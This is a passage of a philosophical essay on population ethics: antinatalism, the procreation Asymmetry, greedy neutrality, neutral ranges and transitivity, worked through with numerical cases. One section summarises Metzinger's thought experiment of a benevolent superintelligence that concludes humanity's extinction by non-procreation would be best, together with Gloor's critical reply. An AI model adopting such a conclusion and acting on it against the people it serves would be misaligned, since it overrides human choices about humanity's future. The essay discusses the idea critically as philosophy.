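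On both Mogensen's reply and Draper's, coming into existence with a happy life is not a harm, but neither reply implies that existing would be *better* for Davina or Jane than never existing. Someone who thinks that a forgone future is no loss to the people who would have lived in it can therefore reject antinatalism and keep the fourth claim.

### Bradley on the meaning of "good"

In *Benatar and the Logic of Betterness*, Bradley (2010) argues that the fourth claim is incoherent. Philosophers have proposed two main ways of defining "good" in terms of "better". On one, something is good if it is better than its absence. If pleasure is good, then it is better than its absence, which Benatar denies. On the other, something is good if it is better than something indifferent. It follows that anything good is better than anything that is not good. The absence of pleasure is not good, so pleasure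 must be better than its absence.

According to Draper, Benatar answers the first version by saying that "the absence of pleasure" can mean its absence from the life of someone who misses out on it. He agrees that this absence is worse. In his later reply to Brill, Benatar draws a related distinction. When we call pleasure good in itself, we may mean that it is good for sentient beings to have pleasure, or that it is good for there to be sentient beings who have it. Benatar accepts the first claim but rejects the second, which would give us a reason to make happy people.

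This seems enough to make the claim coherent. Narveson's slogan about making people happy relies on the same distinction and is not contradictory. One can object to the second definition by saying that pleasure and its absence are incommensurate when nobody exists to miss the pleasure.

Bradley anticipated that reply and had a good objection to it. Benatar says that the absent pleasures of someone who never exists are not states of a person, but the same is true of the absent pains. If this means we can't compare pleasures with their absence, we shouldn't be able to compare pains with their absence either, and then never existing has no advantage in either row of the table. Draper's proposal, on which only pleasure has conditional value, describes the difference that Benatar needs but does not explain it.

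Bradley's other argument against incommensurability is weaker. He reasons that since absent pain is comparable with pain, pain with pleasure, and one absence with another, pleasure must be comparable with its absence too. But two things can both be better than a third and still be incommensurate with each other.

### Boonin's two principles

Boonin offered a way to keep the duty not to create miserable people without treating happy lives as harms. His first principle treats absent pain and absent pleasure symmetrically. If a person's life would serve their interests, the absence of its pleasures is worse than their presence, and if it would go against their interests, the absence of its pains is better. His second principle is that, other things being equal, it is wrong to choose an option if there will then be an actual person for whom your act made things worse. Creating a miserable child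 is wrong on this principle because the child will exist, but failing to create a happy child is not, because there will be no actual child for whom things were made worse.

One of Benatar's three replies is that Boonin's first principle leaves open *which* lives serve a person's interests, so an antinatalist can accept it and add that none do. That is correct, but Boonin only needed to explain the everyday judgments in a way that someone can accept without becoming an antinatalist, and his principles allow this even if they do not refute antinatalism.

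Boonin's account explains the judgment about duties but contradicts the other three. If the absence of happy islanders is worse than their presence, an uninhabited island gives us something to regret even though nobody did wrong. This is a real problem for Boonin, but how serious it is depends on how strong the other three judgments are as evidence, and the one about islands is fairly weak.

Benatar also asks why we should accept Boonin's second principle rather than its mirror image, on which it is wrong to *fail* to choose an option if there would then be an actual person for whom your act made things better. The mirror image requires us to create happy people. As with Frick's theory, we can't object that nobody suffers if we fail to create them, since nobody benefits if we avoid creating a miserable person. But Benatar's own theory has the same problem, because he must explain why absent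 pain is good even when it benefits no one, while absent pleasure is bad only when it deprives someone. He leaves this difference unexplained, describing it as a fundamental moral truth.

### Bad lives and missing consent

Benatar has a separate argument that lives are much worse than we think. He points to hunger, tiredness, frustration, illness and grief, and thinks that we overlook how bad they are because we are prone to optimism, lower our expectations and compare ourselves with people who are no better off. Magnusson (2019) argues that this argument, not the asymmetry, is what supports antinatalism. But Leak (2026), in *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?*, contends that if lives are as bad as Benatar says, death is good for most people who are already alive, which Benatar denies. The argument also concerns lives as they are now, so it casts doubt on whether people in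 a forgone future would be happy, but not on the value of happy people. Another argument for antinatalism starts from consent. Surgeons may operate on an unconscious patient to prevent a greater harm, but parents impose the harms of life on a child who was in no danger before. *On the Consent-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism* (Magnusson 2026) defends this argument against the replies that parents may act paternalistically, that we can presume the child's consent, and that parents can make up for the harms later. A critic can still question whether consent is needed, because asking for consent normally protects someone who could have been left alone, and if a child is never created, there is no one to leave alone.

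### Satisfied desires and no desires

Benatar illustrates his table with two people, Sick and Healthy. Sick often falls ill but recovers quickly, while Healthy never falls ill but would recover slowly. The capacity for quick recovery is good for Sick, but it does not make Sick better off than Healthy, who has no use for it. Benatar thinks pleasure is likewise good for those who exist but gives them no advantage over never existing.

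However, quick recovery is a remedy, good only because of the illness it cures, whereas pleasure seems good in itself. Brill's criticism centres on this difference. Benatar replies that the example was meant to illustrate the asymmetry and that his case does not depend on it. But there is a theory on which good things are like remedies.

The German philosopher Christoph Fehige defended it in a 1998 paper, *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, under the name antifrustrationism. He held that a frustrated desire is bad, but that a satisfied desire is no better than no desire at all. Suppose we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her wish for that tree to be red. Her wish comes true, but we do not seem to have done her any good. On Fehige's view, what matters is that people have no unsatisfied desires, whether because we satisfy a desire or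 because we never create it.

Suppose a theory counts each frustrated desire as −1 and each satisfied desire as 0. Someone with ten thousand desires, all but one of them satisfied, scores −1. Someone who never exists scores 0, as does someone whose every desire is satisfied. Benatar reaches nearly the same verdicts: a single disappointment makes a life worse than never existing, and a flawless life is neither better nor worse. On this theory, a supercluster full of people could at best be as good as an empty one.

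Fehige reaches these verdicts without giving any value to the absence of pain in someone who never exists. He puts all outcomes on one scale, so Bradley's puzzles about "good" and "better" do not arise. His theory also covers people who already exist, since on his view giving Kate a new desire and then satisfying it does not make her better off either.

Antifrustrationism also avoids the problem in the Davina case, by rejecting the second step. Suppose that Davina has two desires in the mild life, both satisfied, and six in the mixed life, five of them satisfied. The antifrustrationist scores the mild life at 0 and the mixed life at −1, so need not accept that the mixed life is better. If Davina already existed and wanted the richer life, denying it to her would frustrate that desire, so the theory does not imply that ambitious people should want less. But it does imply that, when choosing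 which life to create, we should create the Davina who wants almost nothing.

That is a serious drawback, and desires like Kate's may make it look less serious than it is. We would not miss a wish for a red tree, but we might think a life without love of music or friends is worse for it, even if the person never wanted either. People also enjoy some things before they have any desire for them, such as a song they happen to hear for the first time. Fehige could say that we all have a standing desire for pleasant experiences, but a critic will answer that we want them because they are good.

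### Extinction by choice and by argument

The University of Cape Town's *Better Never to Have Been* page, where Benatar collects responses to his book, lists among its conclusions that it would be better if humanity became extinct through having no new people. He does not want anyone to be killed. Because he believes that extinction will come eventually, he thinks an earlier end is better, as fewer people will have come into existence by then. He recognises that a sudden stop to births could be terrible for the last generation, who would grow old with nobody to look after them, and he considers whether having a limited number of further children could be justified so that the population declines gradually.

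Roberts describes antinatalism as the view that extinction is better even if the additional people would be happy and would make things worse for nobody else. This description fits Benatar's view as long as the happy people suffer at least a little. If their lives contained nothing bad, the asymmetry would give him no reason for or against creating them. He would be indifferent to a future of 10^38 such lives, but if each life included a single headache, he would count 10^38 harms.

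In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, the German philosopher Metzinger (2017) imagines an artificial superintelligence that arrives at antinatalism by itself. It is altruistic, fully respects human interests and knows more about ethics than we do. It discovers that biological creatures almost never achieve even a neutral balance of good and bad experiences. It also finds that suffering has an urgency that happiness lacks, and it knows that no one can suffer from not existing. It concludes that non-existence would be best for all future conscious beings on Earth. According to Metzinger, people cannot see this because evolution has given them an "existence bias", which makes them do almost anything to stay alive.

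Metzinger says this is not a prediction and assigns it no probability. He wants to show that a rational and compassionate agent could conceivably adopt antinatalism as an ethical insight, without malfunctioning or misunderstanding its goals. The most important step is the discovery about the balance of experiences, which is closer to Benatar's claim that lives are bad than to his asymmetry. An AI that found most lives to be happy would need another argument, such as Benatar's table, to reach the same conclusion. It could not rely only on the fact that no one can suffer from not existing, because no one can enjoy it either.

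Metzinger allows that the discovery might be false, or that we could make it false. In a second scenario, the superintelligence helps people alter their minds so that their lives become worth living overall. Many wild animals would still suffer, and he doubts that even a superintelligence could free them.

In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Gloor doubts that there is one correct way to teach an AI ethics. Its creators would first have to decide what they meant by "ethics". If the AI learned people's values from their actual choices, it would never classify the wish to go on living as a bias. If it tried to work out what people would want after more thought, it would have to choose among many ways of resolving conflicts between their desires. The antinatalist verdict would therefore partly reflect its creators' decisions. Gloor takes suffering very seriously, but he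 favours a goal that people with different values could support. He thinks this goal would probably exclude universal antinatalism, but could include a future of flourishing beings who suffer comparatively little.

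## Futures that mix happy and miserable lives

Even in the future Gloor hopes for, flourishing beings would suffer a little. A civilisation of trillions would almost certainly include some people with miserable lives. Because only the misery counts under the axiological Asymmetry, the view seems to make extinction the better outcome, as in Holtug's example of the last people on Earth.

But Mogensen points out that the argument tacitly relies on what Frick calls the Decomposition Principle, the claim that combining something bad with something neutral always gives a result that is bad overall. This follows from simple arithmetic (−1 plus 0 is −1) only if "neutral" means "worth zero", and defenders of the Asymmetry have good reason to deny that it does.

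### Why "neutral" cannot mean "equally good"

Brown's case of Jemima showed that better and worse painless lives cannot all be exactly as good for her as never existing, and the same reasoning applies to populations. Suppose that adding Eve with a mildly good life (welfare 1) and adding her with an excellent life (welfare 100) were each exactly as good as not adding her. Then the two outcomes with Eve would be equally good, even though the second is far better for Eve and worse for nobody.

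In *Should We Value Population?*, Broome (2005) uses this kind of reasoning to show that at most one level of welfare can be neutral in the sense that adding a person at that level is exactly as good as not adding them. But the intuition behind Narveson's slogan, which Broome shares, is that a whole range of levels is neutral. We are against adding people whose lives are full of suffering, and some of us may favour adding people whose lives are extraordinarily good, but the levels in between seem to form a wide "neutral range". For someone who thinks that no amount of happiness makes adding a life an improvement, the range has no upper limit.

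To keep the range, Broome considers treating the addition of a person within it as incommensurate with not adding that person. He illustrates incommensurate options with Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who could stay in France with a mother who desperately needed him or leave to join the Free French Forces. The values at stake were so different that perhaps neither choice was better. But the two choices were not exactly equal in value, since a slightly safer journey to Britain would not have made leaving the better one.

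This removes the contradiction about Eve. Adding her at 1 and adding her at 100 are both incommensurate with not adding her, but adding her at 100 can still be better than adding her at 1. Two options that are both equal to a third must be equal to each other, whereas being incommensurate with a third leaves open how they rank against each other.

### Mogensen's three populations

Mogensen uses three possible populations to show that the case for extinction fails if neutrality means incommensurateness. The populations' names come from Southan's short account of the paper in *Summary*.

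| | Poppy | Diego | Eva |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | never exists | never exists |
| B | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 5 | −1 | 5 |

Population C adds one miserable person and one happy person to A, so it is a small version of Holtug's mixed future. By the Decomposition Principle, C is worse than A. But the Asymmetry, together with a plausible judgment about B and C, implies that it is not:

1. B is not worse than A, because B only adds two happy people.
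2. C is better than B. The same people exist in both, Diego loses 2 and Eva gains 4.
3. If A were better than C, it would also be better than B, which contradicts step 1.
4. So C is not worse than A.

C is not better than A either. We could improve C by raising Diego from −1 to 1, so if C were better than A, the improved version would be too. But the improved version is just A with two more happy people, and under the Asymmetry, adding them does not make things better. C and A are therefore incommensurate.

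Broome calls this greedy neutrality. Adding Eva is neutral in itself, but it can cancel the badness of adding Diego, so that adding both does not make things worse. Mogensen concludes that the Asymmetry does not imply that extinction would be better, and he makes the same argument about a single life in the Davina case.

The argument that happy lives can cancel misery works whenever a mixed population is better than one in which the same people all have slightly happy lives. If we rank populations of the same people by their total welfare, it works for any future in which happiness exceeds misery, however narrowly. It does not work if misery exceeds happiness.

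The judgment in step 2 is open to dispute because it trades one person's misery for another's gain. Suppose misery counts a hundred times as much as happiness, as the median answer to one of the survey questions suggested. Diego's −1 then counts as −100, which makes C much worse than B. But the argument would still succeed with enough people like Eva. Only someone who thinks that *no* amount of happiness for others can make up for Diego's misery can reject every version of the argument, and they will need some other reply to Holtug.

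### Broome's objection to greedy neutrality

Broome thinks that greedy neutrality is a good reason to give up neutrality. In the kind of case that troubled him, the harm falls on someone who exists anyway, such as a man who might die at sixty instead of eighty. Mogensen gives a numerical example with three outcomes: a man lives alone at welfare level 5, he lives at 5 with a woman at 1, or both of them live at 4. The third outcome is better than the second, because it has more total welfare and shares it equally. The second is not worse than the first, because it only adds a happy person. So the third is not worse than the first either, even though the man has lost a unit of welfare and the only other change, the addition of the woman, is supposed to be neutral.

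Neutrality seems attractive at first, partly because it lets us ignore how our choices affect the size of the population. When economists estimate the value of safer roads, they count the people saved but not their future children and grandchildren. Without neutrality, these descendants could matter more than all the people saved.

Broome's main example is climate change. Writing in 2005, he expected it to kill hundreds of thousands of people a year for longer than anyone could foresee. It will also change how many people ever live, because the dead will have no more children and because huge numbers of people will have to leave places that become uninhabitable. If such changes in population were neutral in the ordinary sense, we could set them aside and conclude that climate change is terrible. But greedy neutrality can cancel the badness of the deaths, whether the population goes up or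 down. This is more likely the larger the change in population, and a change that continues from generation to generation will be very large. Broome says we would have to conclude that climate change is probably neutral, which he finds absurd.

Greedy neutrality can also cancel good things. Suppose we can raise Poppy's wellbeing from 5 to 6, but doing so will also create Diego at 1. Neutrality implies that leaving Poppy at 5 and creating Diego at 10 is not better than Poppy existing alone at 5. Raising Poppy to 6 and creating Diego at 1 is worse than leaving Poppy at 5 and creating Diego at 10, so it is not better than Poppy existing alone at 5 either, even though Poppy gains and adding Diego is supposed to be neutral.

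If settling space would make everyone alive somewhat better off and also create trillions of happy people, greedy neutrality can imply that staying on Earth is no worse, even though everyone alive would be worse off. This supports the claim that nothing is lost when happy people never exist, but it also ignores losses to people who do exist.

Broome concludes that we must reject neutrality as a claim about goodness. He admits that this is uncomfortable, because if there is at most one neutral level, nearly every change in population is good or bad, and we do not yet know how to value such changes. The effect of climate change on population might even be good enough to outweigh the deaths it causes. But he thinks a deontic version of the intuition could still hold. Perhaps a couple would make the world better by having a child but have no responsibility to do so, and humanity may likewise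 be entitled to ignore the good or bad effects of a change in its numbers.

### Reasons that justify but do not require

A deontic version of the asymmetry still has to account for miserable lives. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, calls the basic case Mixed Addition. We can create nobody, or we can create Eve and Cain with welfare 10 each and Abel with welfare −1. A theory that requires us to minimise harm requires us to create nobody, since only Abel would be harmed. In a talk about the paper, Thomas adds Adam, who represents the current generation and has welfare 10 whatever we do. Abel could complain about being created, but no one could complain if we created nobody. A simple complaint theory therefore appears not just to permit extinction but to encourage it.

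Thomas finds this unconvincing and suggests borrowing an idea from the philosopher Joshua Gert, whose *Requiring and justifying* (2003) argues that a reason has two kinds of strength. Requiring strength is the power to make an otherwise optional act required, and justifying strength is the power to make an otherwise impermissible act permissible.

Gert was writing about rational action in general, and his examples include people who risk injury to help others. Running a serious risk of injury for nothing would be irrational. Running that risk becomes rational if it would greatly benefit other people, but someone who declines is not irrational. As Miller explains in *Brute Rationality*, a review of Gert's 2004 book of the same name, Gert denies that a reason with enough justifying strength must eventually become a requirement.

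In Mixed Addition, we can say that the happiness of Eve and Cain has justifying strength but no requiring strength, while Abel's misery has requiring strength. If Abel were the only person we could create, we would have to refrain. Because Eve and Cain would exist too, we may go ahead, but we do not have to. In Thomas's words, a good life can "offset, but not outweigh" a bad one. Aaron's lamppost, which holds the dog back without pulling it the other way, illustrates much the same idea.

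Thomas tentatively accepts the Group-Level Asymmetry, a general principle for choices that affect nobody else. Under this principle, we ought not to create a group of people if their lives would be bad on average, and we may create them but need not if their lives would be good on average.

One advantage of this approach over greedy neutrality is that it doesn't imply anything about whether a world with Abel is worse than one without him, so we can think that his misery makes the world worse and still think it permissible to create all three people. We can also try to limit what happiness justifies.

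Such limits are hard to defend, however. Suppose Adam can live alone at 10, or live at 9 with Eve and Cain, who are also at 9. On a hard view, we may not create happy people if doing so makes anyone who exists anyway worse off, so we must leave Adam at 10. On a soft view, we may do either. Thomas notes that many theorists are drawn to the hard verdict, but finds it puzzling that happy lives could justify creating someone miserable yet not justify making an existing person worse off. This is especially puzzling because Adam would still be at 9, while Abel's whole life is worse than nothing. A defender of the hard view might reply that Adam already has a claim on us and Abel does not, but if that were enough to discount Abel's misery, we would also be allowed to create Abel by himself.

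### Beckstead's explorers and the cautious mother

Beckstead argues in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013) against the strict view that the misery of added people counts in full and their happiness counts for nothing. In one case, explorers reach a planet with no sentient life. Very happy beings will probably evolve there soon, but there is a small risk that a few of them will have lives not worth living. The planet has no resources that anyone wants, so the explorers destroy it to be safe. The strict view implies that they did the right thing, but Beckstead thinks they clearly made things worse.

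Another case concerns a mother who has to choose between two prospects for a future child:

| | 99.99 per cent chance | 0.01 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | a rich and flourishing life | a life not worth living |
| Option 2 | a neutral life | a neutral life |

Option 1 seems much better, but the strict view favours option 2. That view gives no weight to happiness, so option 1 has only a possible downside.

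Someone could reply that we should judge the child's prospects as a whole, and that option 1 offers excellent prospects. Beckstead answers that an act that could turn out badly and could not turn out well must be bad in expectation. This is essentially the Decomposition Principle applied to chances instead of people, so anyone who has rejected that principle for populations has little reason to accept it here. A more direct reply is that a flourishing life can be better for the child than a neutral one, even if both are incommensurate with no life at all, so option 1 does have an upside. Beckstead could make the case harder by supposing that a different child would exist in each of the four outcomes, so that no single child would gain.

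In a third case, everyone agrees to have no more children, nobody is upset, and everyone becomes slightly better off. Beckstead thinks this would still be bad. Greedy neutrality and justifying reasons cannot account for his judgment, because they make a happy future permissible or not worse, but never better. But Knutsson's worry applies here, because people who picture this case may be thinking about the end of human culture rather than the missing happiness.

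Beckstead also considers moderate views, which give added happiness a small weight instead of none. Suppose happiness has a weight of 5 per cent and misery counts in full, and that 95 per cent of future people have lives worth 100 and the rest have lives worth −100. Averaged over everyone, the happy lives add 0.95 × 100 × 0.05, or 4.75, and the miserable lives subtract 0.05 × 100, or 5. The average is −0.25, so on this view it would be better if none of these people existed. Beckstead finds this hard to believe of a society in which 95 per cent of people are happy.

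A larger weight would avoid this result but bring back the problem that moderate views were meant to solve. Suppose a philanthropist can either restore the sight of ten blind people or pay couples to have ten children they would not otherwise have. Beckstead agrees that helping the blind people seems better. But the ten children would enjoy sight and everything else in a good life, so unless their happiness has a low weight, the philanthropist should probably pay the couples.

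Reducing the weight of added misery as well would not help, because we would then have to create a child who suffers terribly rather than let an existing person suffer something much less painful. Any view that relies on a fixed discount faces this difficulty. Greedy neutrality avoids it because it doesn't discount happiness.

### Thornley on neutral ranges

Thornley's *Neutral-Set Views and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* gives a precise method for comparing populations when there is a neutral range. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 4. For each level in the range, we subtract that level from each person's welfare and add up the results. One population is at least as good as another only if its sum is at least as high at every level. If each population has the higher sum at some levels, the two are incommensurate.

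| Population | Sum at level 0 | Sum at level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One person at 20 | 20 | 16 |
| The same person at 19, another at 2 | 21 | 13 |
| The same person at −100, sixty-one others at 2 | 22 | −226 |

Going down the table, the sums rise at level 0 and fall at level 4. So the outcome is not worse if one person's life drops from excellent, at 20, to appalling, at −100, provided that sixty-one people with mediocre lives also come into existence.

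A range that stops at 4 still allows very good lives to add value. The strict Asymmetry needs a range with no upper limit, which makes greediness more extreme. Suppose we can raise ten people from agony at −100 to 100, but doing so will also create one other person at 1. Total welfare would rise by 2,001 units. But if we choose a level above 2,001, we subtract more than 2,001 units for the extra person, and leaving the ten people in agony ranks above rescuing them. The rescue is therefore not better than leaving them as they are. Thomas also notes that on such a view we are never required to create extra people, however much existing people would benefit.

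Thornley strengthens the objection with "blank" lives, which contain nothing good or bad, such as a minute of dreamless sleep. If blank lives are in the neutral range, then a population of blissful people plus enough blank lives is not better than a population of people in torment. Moving the range doesn't solve the problem, because lives with a tiny amount of happiness or suffering will then have the same effect. It is much harder to believe that blank lives could offset some misery than that a trillion flourishing lives might.

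He also objects that a neutral range can imply that no number of lives with one second of happiness is better than a single life with two seconds of it, even if the larger population has far more happiness in total. This objection should worry defenders of the Asymmetry less, because they already deny that adding happy people can make things better.

Thornley proposes that incommensurability comes from imprecise exchange rates between good and bad things. There may be no exact amount of joy that makes up for a given amount of pain, so a mixed future could be neither better nor worse than no future. But this does not make happiness neutral, so it does not support the claim that we lose nothing when a purely happy future never comes about.

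### A trillion happy lives and a million miserable ones

Suppose humanity can create a trillion people with welfare 10 and a million people with welfare −10, without affecting anyone else. About one future person in a million would be miserable. On a strict view that counts only misery, this future scores −10 million and is worse than creating no one. Its score would be the same with 10^38 happy people.

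Greedy neutrality gives a different answer. If all of these people had a welfare level of 1, we would only be adding happy people, so the outcome would not be worse than having no future people. Total welfare would then be about a trillion, compared with nearly ten trillion in the mixed future. If the larger total makes the mixed future better than the uniform one, then the mixed future is not worse than having no future people either. This would hold even if we counted misery half a million times as heavily as happiness. If happy lives instead provide justifying reasons, the trillion happy lives justify creating the million miserable ones, and humanity is permitted either to create this future or not to.

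Now suppose the miserable million are people alive today rather than newcomers. Their welfare is 10, and it would fall to −10 if humanity created the trillion.

| View | The miserable million are newcomers | The miserable million are alive today |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | better than no future people, so required | better than no future people, so required |
| Only misery counts | worse, so forbidden | worse, so forbidden |
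| Greedy neutrality | neither better nor worse | neither better nor worse |
| Happy lives justify (soft) | permitted, not required | permitted, not required |
| Happy lives justify (hard) | permitted, not required | forbidden |

Of these views, only the hard version of the justifying view permits humanity to create the mixed future but forbids sacrificing a million living people for the sake of the trillion. Only its defenders have to explain why happy lives can justify Abel's misery but not Adam's loss of a single unit.

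## Whether adding happy people can be neutral in value

Greedy neutrality answers Holtug's objection about extinction, but it still implies that adding happy lives never makes an outcome better. The most direct argument against this is that love, knowledge and happiness are good, happy people bring more of them into the world, and the more good things there are, the better. Defenders of the classic argument reject the last step, because more good things need not be better *for* anyone. Critics have therefore looked for arguments that avoid this step and rely on comparisons that are harder to reject.

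### Ten billion happy newcomers

In the post signed EJT, Thornley describes one such argument by the philosopher Tomi Francis. The argument involves a case in which a hundred people already exist and ten billion others might come to exist.

| | The hundred | The ten billion |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | never exist |
| B | 41 | 41 |
| C | 40 | 100 |

B seems better than A, since everyone alive gains a unit and the newcomers all have good lives. C seems better than B, because a hundred people lose one unit each and ten billion people gain 59 each. If C is better than B and B is better than A, then C is better than A, provided "better than" is transitive. The hundred have 40 in both A and C, so C differs from A only by adding happy people.

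The step from A to B has the same structure as the case in which Poppy gains a unit and Diego comes into existence, which is not an improvement according to neutrality. Francis starts from the conviction that such a change is an improvement and concludes that neutrality is false. A defender of greedy neutrality can deny that B is better than A, but that denial is harder to believe here because the newcomers would be exactly as well off as everyone else.

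Denying that C is better than B looks no easier. An egalitarian might dislike the gap between 40 and 100, but the worst-off people lose only one unit.

The two steps can also support a stronger conclusion than Francis's. Suppose there is one newcomer for each existing person, and that total welfare decides between outcomes containing the same people. An outcome with existing people at −17 and newcomers at 100 would then be better than one with everyone at 41 (83 units per pair instead of 82), and so better than one with existing people at 40 and no newcomers. A newcomer's 100 units would make up for an existing person's loss of 57, so added happiness couldn't be discounted to a hundredth of its weight. A defender of such a discount could fairly reply that this casts doubt on ranking outcomes by their totals. But the original case doesn't depend on totals, only on a great benefit to ten billion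 people being worth a tiny loss to a hundred.

### Preventing misery and adding happiness

In an online discussion in March 2025, Mogensen gave an argument that is even more awkward for people who accept the whole Asymmetry. He thinks he got it from Thomas, who may have got it from Francis.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −2 | never exists | never exists |
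| B | 5 | never exists | 2 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 2 | never exists |
| D | 5 | −2 | 6 | never exists |

If B comes about instead of A, a miserable person never exists and two happy people do. It is hard to see how that could fail to be better, yet four claims together imply that it isn't:

1. B and C are equally good, because each contains three people, at 5, 2 and 2.
2. D is at least as good as C. The same people exist in both, and the total is 9 in both.
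3. D is not better than A, because it only adds a happy person. This is neutrality.
4. The relation "at least as good as" is transitive, so if B were better than A, D would be better than A too.

Mogensen mistakenly says that D has more total welfare than C. The totals are equal, but equality is enough for the argument. Raising Person 3's welfare from 6 to 7, or even 700, would make D clearly better without affecting the third claim.

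The same steps work on a much larger scale. Suppose ten billion people will live at −100, and that in the alternative none of them exists and 110 billion different people live at 2. Neutrality implies that the alternative is not better. By neutrality, adding 100 billion people at 13 to the miserable ten billion is no improvement. But this larger population has a total of 300 billion, more than the 220 billion it would have if everyone in it lived at 2, so the alternative is no improvement either. The half of the Asymmetry about happy people therefore limits the half about miserable ones. Preventing ten billion miserable lives makes things better if nobody replaces them, but not if 110 billion happy people do.

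A defender could drop the second claim by denying that one person's happiness can make up for another's misery. But the greedy-neutrality reply to Holtug relies on the same kind of trade-off, so the defender would lose that reply.

The first claim is more open to attack. Person 4 exists only in B and Person 2 only in C, so a person-affecting theorist might call the two outcomes incommensurate. Francis has a second argument that makes this harder. Adam already exists, and either Eve or Steve will join him:

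| | Adam | Eve | Steve |
|---|---|---|---|
| First outcome | 99 | 100 | never exists |
| Second outcome | 100 | 99 | never exists |
| Third outcome | 99 | never exists | 1 |

The first two are equally good, since Adam and Eve swap places. The second is better than the third, because Adam gains and a very happy Eve replaces a barely happy Steve. So the first is better than the third, although Adam has 99 in both. If replacing one possible person with a happier one can be an improvement, Mogensen does not need B and C to be exactly equal. We can raise Person 2's welfare to 6 in C, which makes C better than B, and raise Person 3's to 11 in D, which keeps D better than C. To resist this argument, the defender would have to say that swapping Steve for Eve cancels Adam's gain, which is greedy neutrality again.

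Conflict with a plausible claim is not enough reason to reject neutrality. Greaves (2017) explains in *Population axiology*, a survey of the field, that a series of theorems rules out satisfying all of our attractive principles at once. Choosing a theory means choosing which intuition one is "least unwilling to give up", and total utilitarians must accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Defenders of neutrality can therefore look for the principle that is easiest to give up.

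### Rankings that depend on the options

One candidate is the principle that whether B is better than A does not depend on which other options are available. In Francis's first case, a defender can say that B is better than A if those are the only options, but not if C is also available, because choosing B would then be unjust to the ten billion people who could have had 100. Thornley is unconvinced, because the ten billion get 41 like everyone else and are harmed only in comparison with what they could have had, like a stranger to whom you give £10 when you could have given £11.

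Michael St Jules, who shares the person-affecting intuition, commented on Thornley's post and suggested a more systematic approach based on work by the economist Partha Dasgupta. We first discard any option that is worse than another with the same people, then compare the remaining options by how well necessary people fare. The first step rules out B, because C is better for the same people. A and C then tie, because the hundred have 40 in each. St Jules defends the first step by appealing to regret. If we settled on B, the ten billion would no longer be contingent, and we would wish we had chosen C for their sake. Since we can foresee this, he argues, we should treat the choice as one between A and C. Thornley replied that we could just as well regret choosing A over B. He found the reasoning more plausible as a defence of our *permission* to choose A.

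St Jules mentions a wide variant of this method, which also discards an option if it is worse than another with the same *number* of people. Mogensen's four outcomes reveal a problem with this variant. If we raise Person 3 to 7 in D, then D has the highest total of the three-person outcomes and eliminates both B and C. That leaves A and D, which are equally good for Person 1 and for the miserable Person 2. So we may choose A, but not B, in which the miserable person never exists. The narrow variant discards only C, and it can favour B if we also count misery against an option. But it never compares different people, so it can't help with Clare's choice between two possible children.

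Mogensen objects to the whole strategy, arguing that outcomes need not be options for anyone. A, B and C could be three ways that life on a distant planet might have turned out by chance. We can still ask which would have been best, even though none was "available" to anyone and nobody treated the ten billion unjustly. If a happy person who comes to exist by chance makes things better, it is hard to see why one we create on purpose would not.

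Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, raises this objection against Frick, who had adopted an option-dependent view the year before. The case has three possible outcomes: a man lives alone at welfare level 5, he lives at 5 and a woman at 1, or both live at 4. Frick wants to say that the third outcome is worse than the first. He holds that when all three are available, the second is unjust to the woman and therefore worse than the first, so it can no longer be used as an intermediate step in arguing that the third is not worse than the first. But his reason for ranking the third below the first is that everyone in it is worse off than everyone in the first, and this is true whether or not anybody chose it.

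A defender could apply the same rules to any set of outcomes, even when nobody is choosing among them. But then whether B is better than A would depend on which other outcomes someone happens to include in the set.

Meacham thinks critics need to argue for option-independence rather than assume it, because our ordinary moral judgments already depend on which alternatives are available. We don't blame a poor couple for raising a child on very little, but we would blame a millionaire who did so for no reason. Meacham seems right about judgments of conduct, but it is much less clear that the child's modest upbringing is a worse *outcome* when the parents are rich.

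### Giving up transitivity

Alternatively, one could agree that B is better than A and C better than B, but deny that C is therefore better than A. Person-affecting views give some reason for this. The ten billion exist in both B and C, so on such a view their gain counts when we compare those two. They don't exist in A, so their happiness doesn't count when we compare C with A. Since the people who count change from one comparison to the next, we should perhaps expect transitivity to fail. Mogensen's point about outcomes that nobody chose does not apply here, because each comparison involves only two outcomes and no list of options.

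Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have doubted or denied transitivity, largely because of its role in arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion. Temkin's argument, as Weber (2007) describes it in *Is equality essentially comparative?*, relies on the idea that we can judge the same inequality differently depending on what we compare it with. Weber rejects both that idea and the argument based on it.

The usual defence of transitivity is that values do not change with context. If each outcome has one fixed value, and C's is higher than B's and B's is higher than A's, then C's must be higher than A's. But Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of transitivity*, argues that transitivity can fail even if values never change, provided that they have several dimensions that do not simply add up. So a defender of neutrality can reject transitivity without claiming that the value of a happy life varies with the comparison.

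Giving up transitivity causes trouble when we have to choose. If C is changed so that the hundred have 39 instead of 40 and the newcomers still have 100, it is still better than B, which is still better than A. But if adding happy people is neutral and does not cancel harms, A is better than the new C, because the hundred lose a unit. Each outcome is then worse than one of the others. A defender could break the cycle by making neutrality greedy again, but avoiding greediness was one of the main attractions of giving up transitivity. Otherwise we need another rule for choosing when no option is best. Thomas faces a similar problem with "ought to choose A over B", which can also be intransitive, and proposes a way to deal with it.

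Giving up transitivity also buys less than its supporters hoped. Francis (2023), in *Intrapersonal Arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion*, derives a similarly unwelcome result without it. To put numbers on his argument, imagine a thousand groups of ten billion possible people and two lotteries:

| | 1,000 chances in 1,001 | 1 chance in 1,001 |
|---|---|---|
| First lottery | one random group exists, at 100 | all the groups exist, at 1 |
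| Second lottery | one random group exists, at 2 | all the groups exist, at 100 |

Each possible person has the same chance of existing in the lone group as of existing alongside everyone else. The first lottery therefore gives each of them equal chances of 100 and 1, and the second gives equal chances of 100 and 2, so the second is better for everyone who might exist. If that makes the second lottery better overall, we should prefer it, even though it almost certainly replaces ten billion excellent lives with ten billion mediocre ones.

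### Two points of view and no common scale

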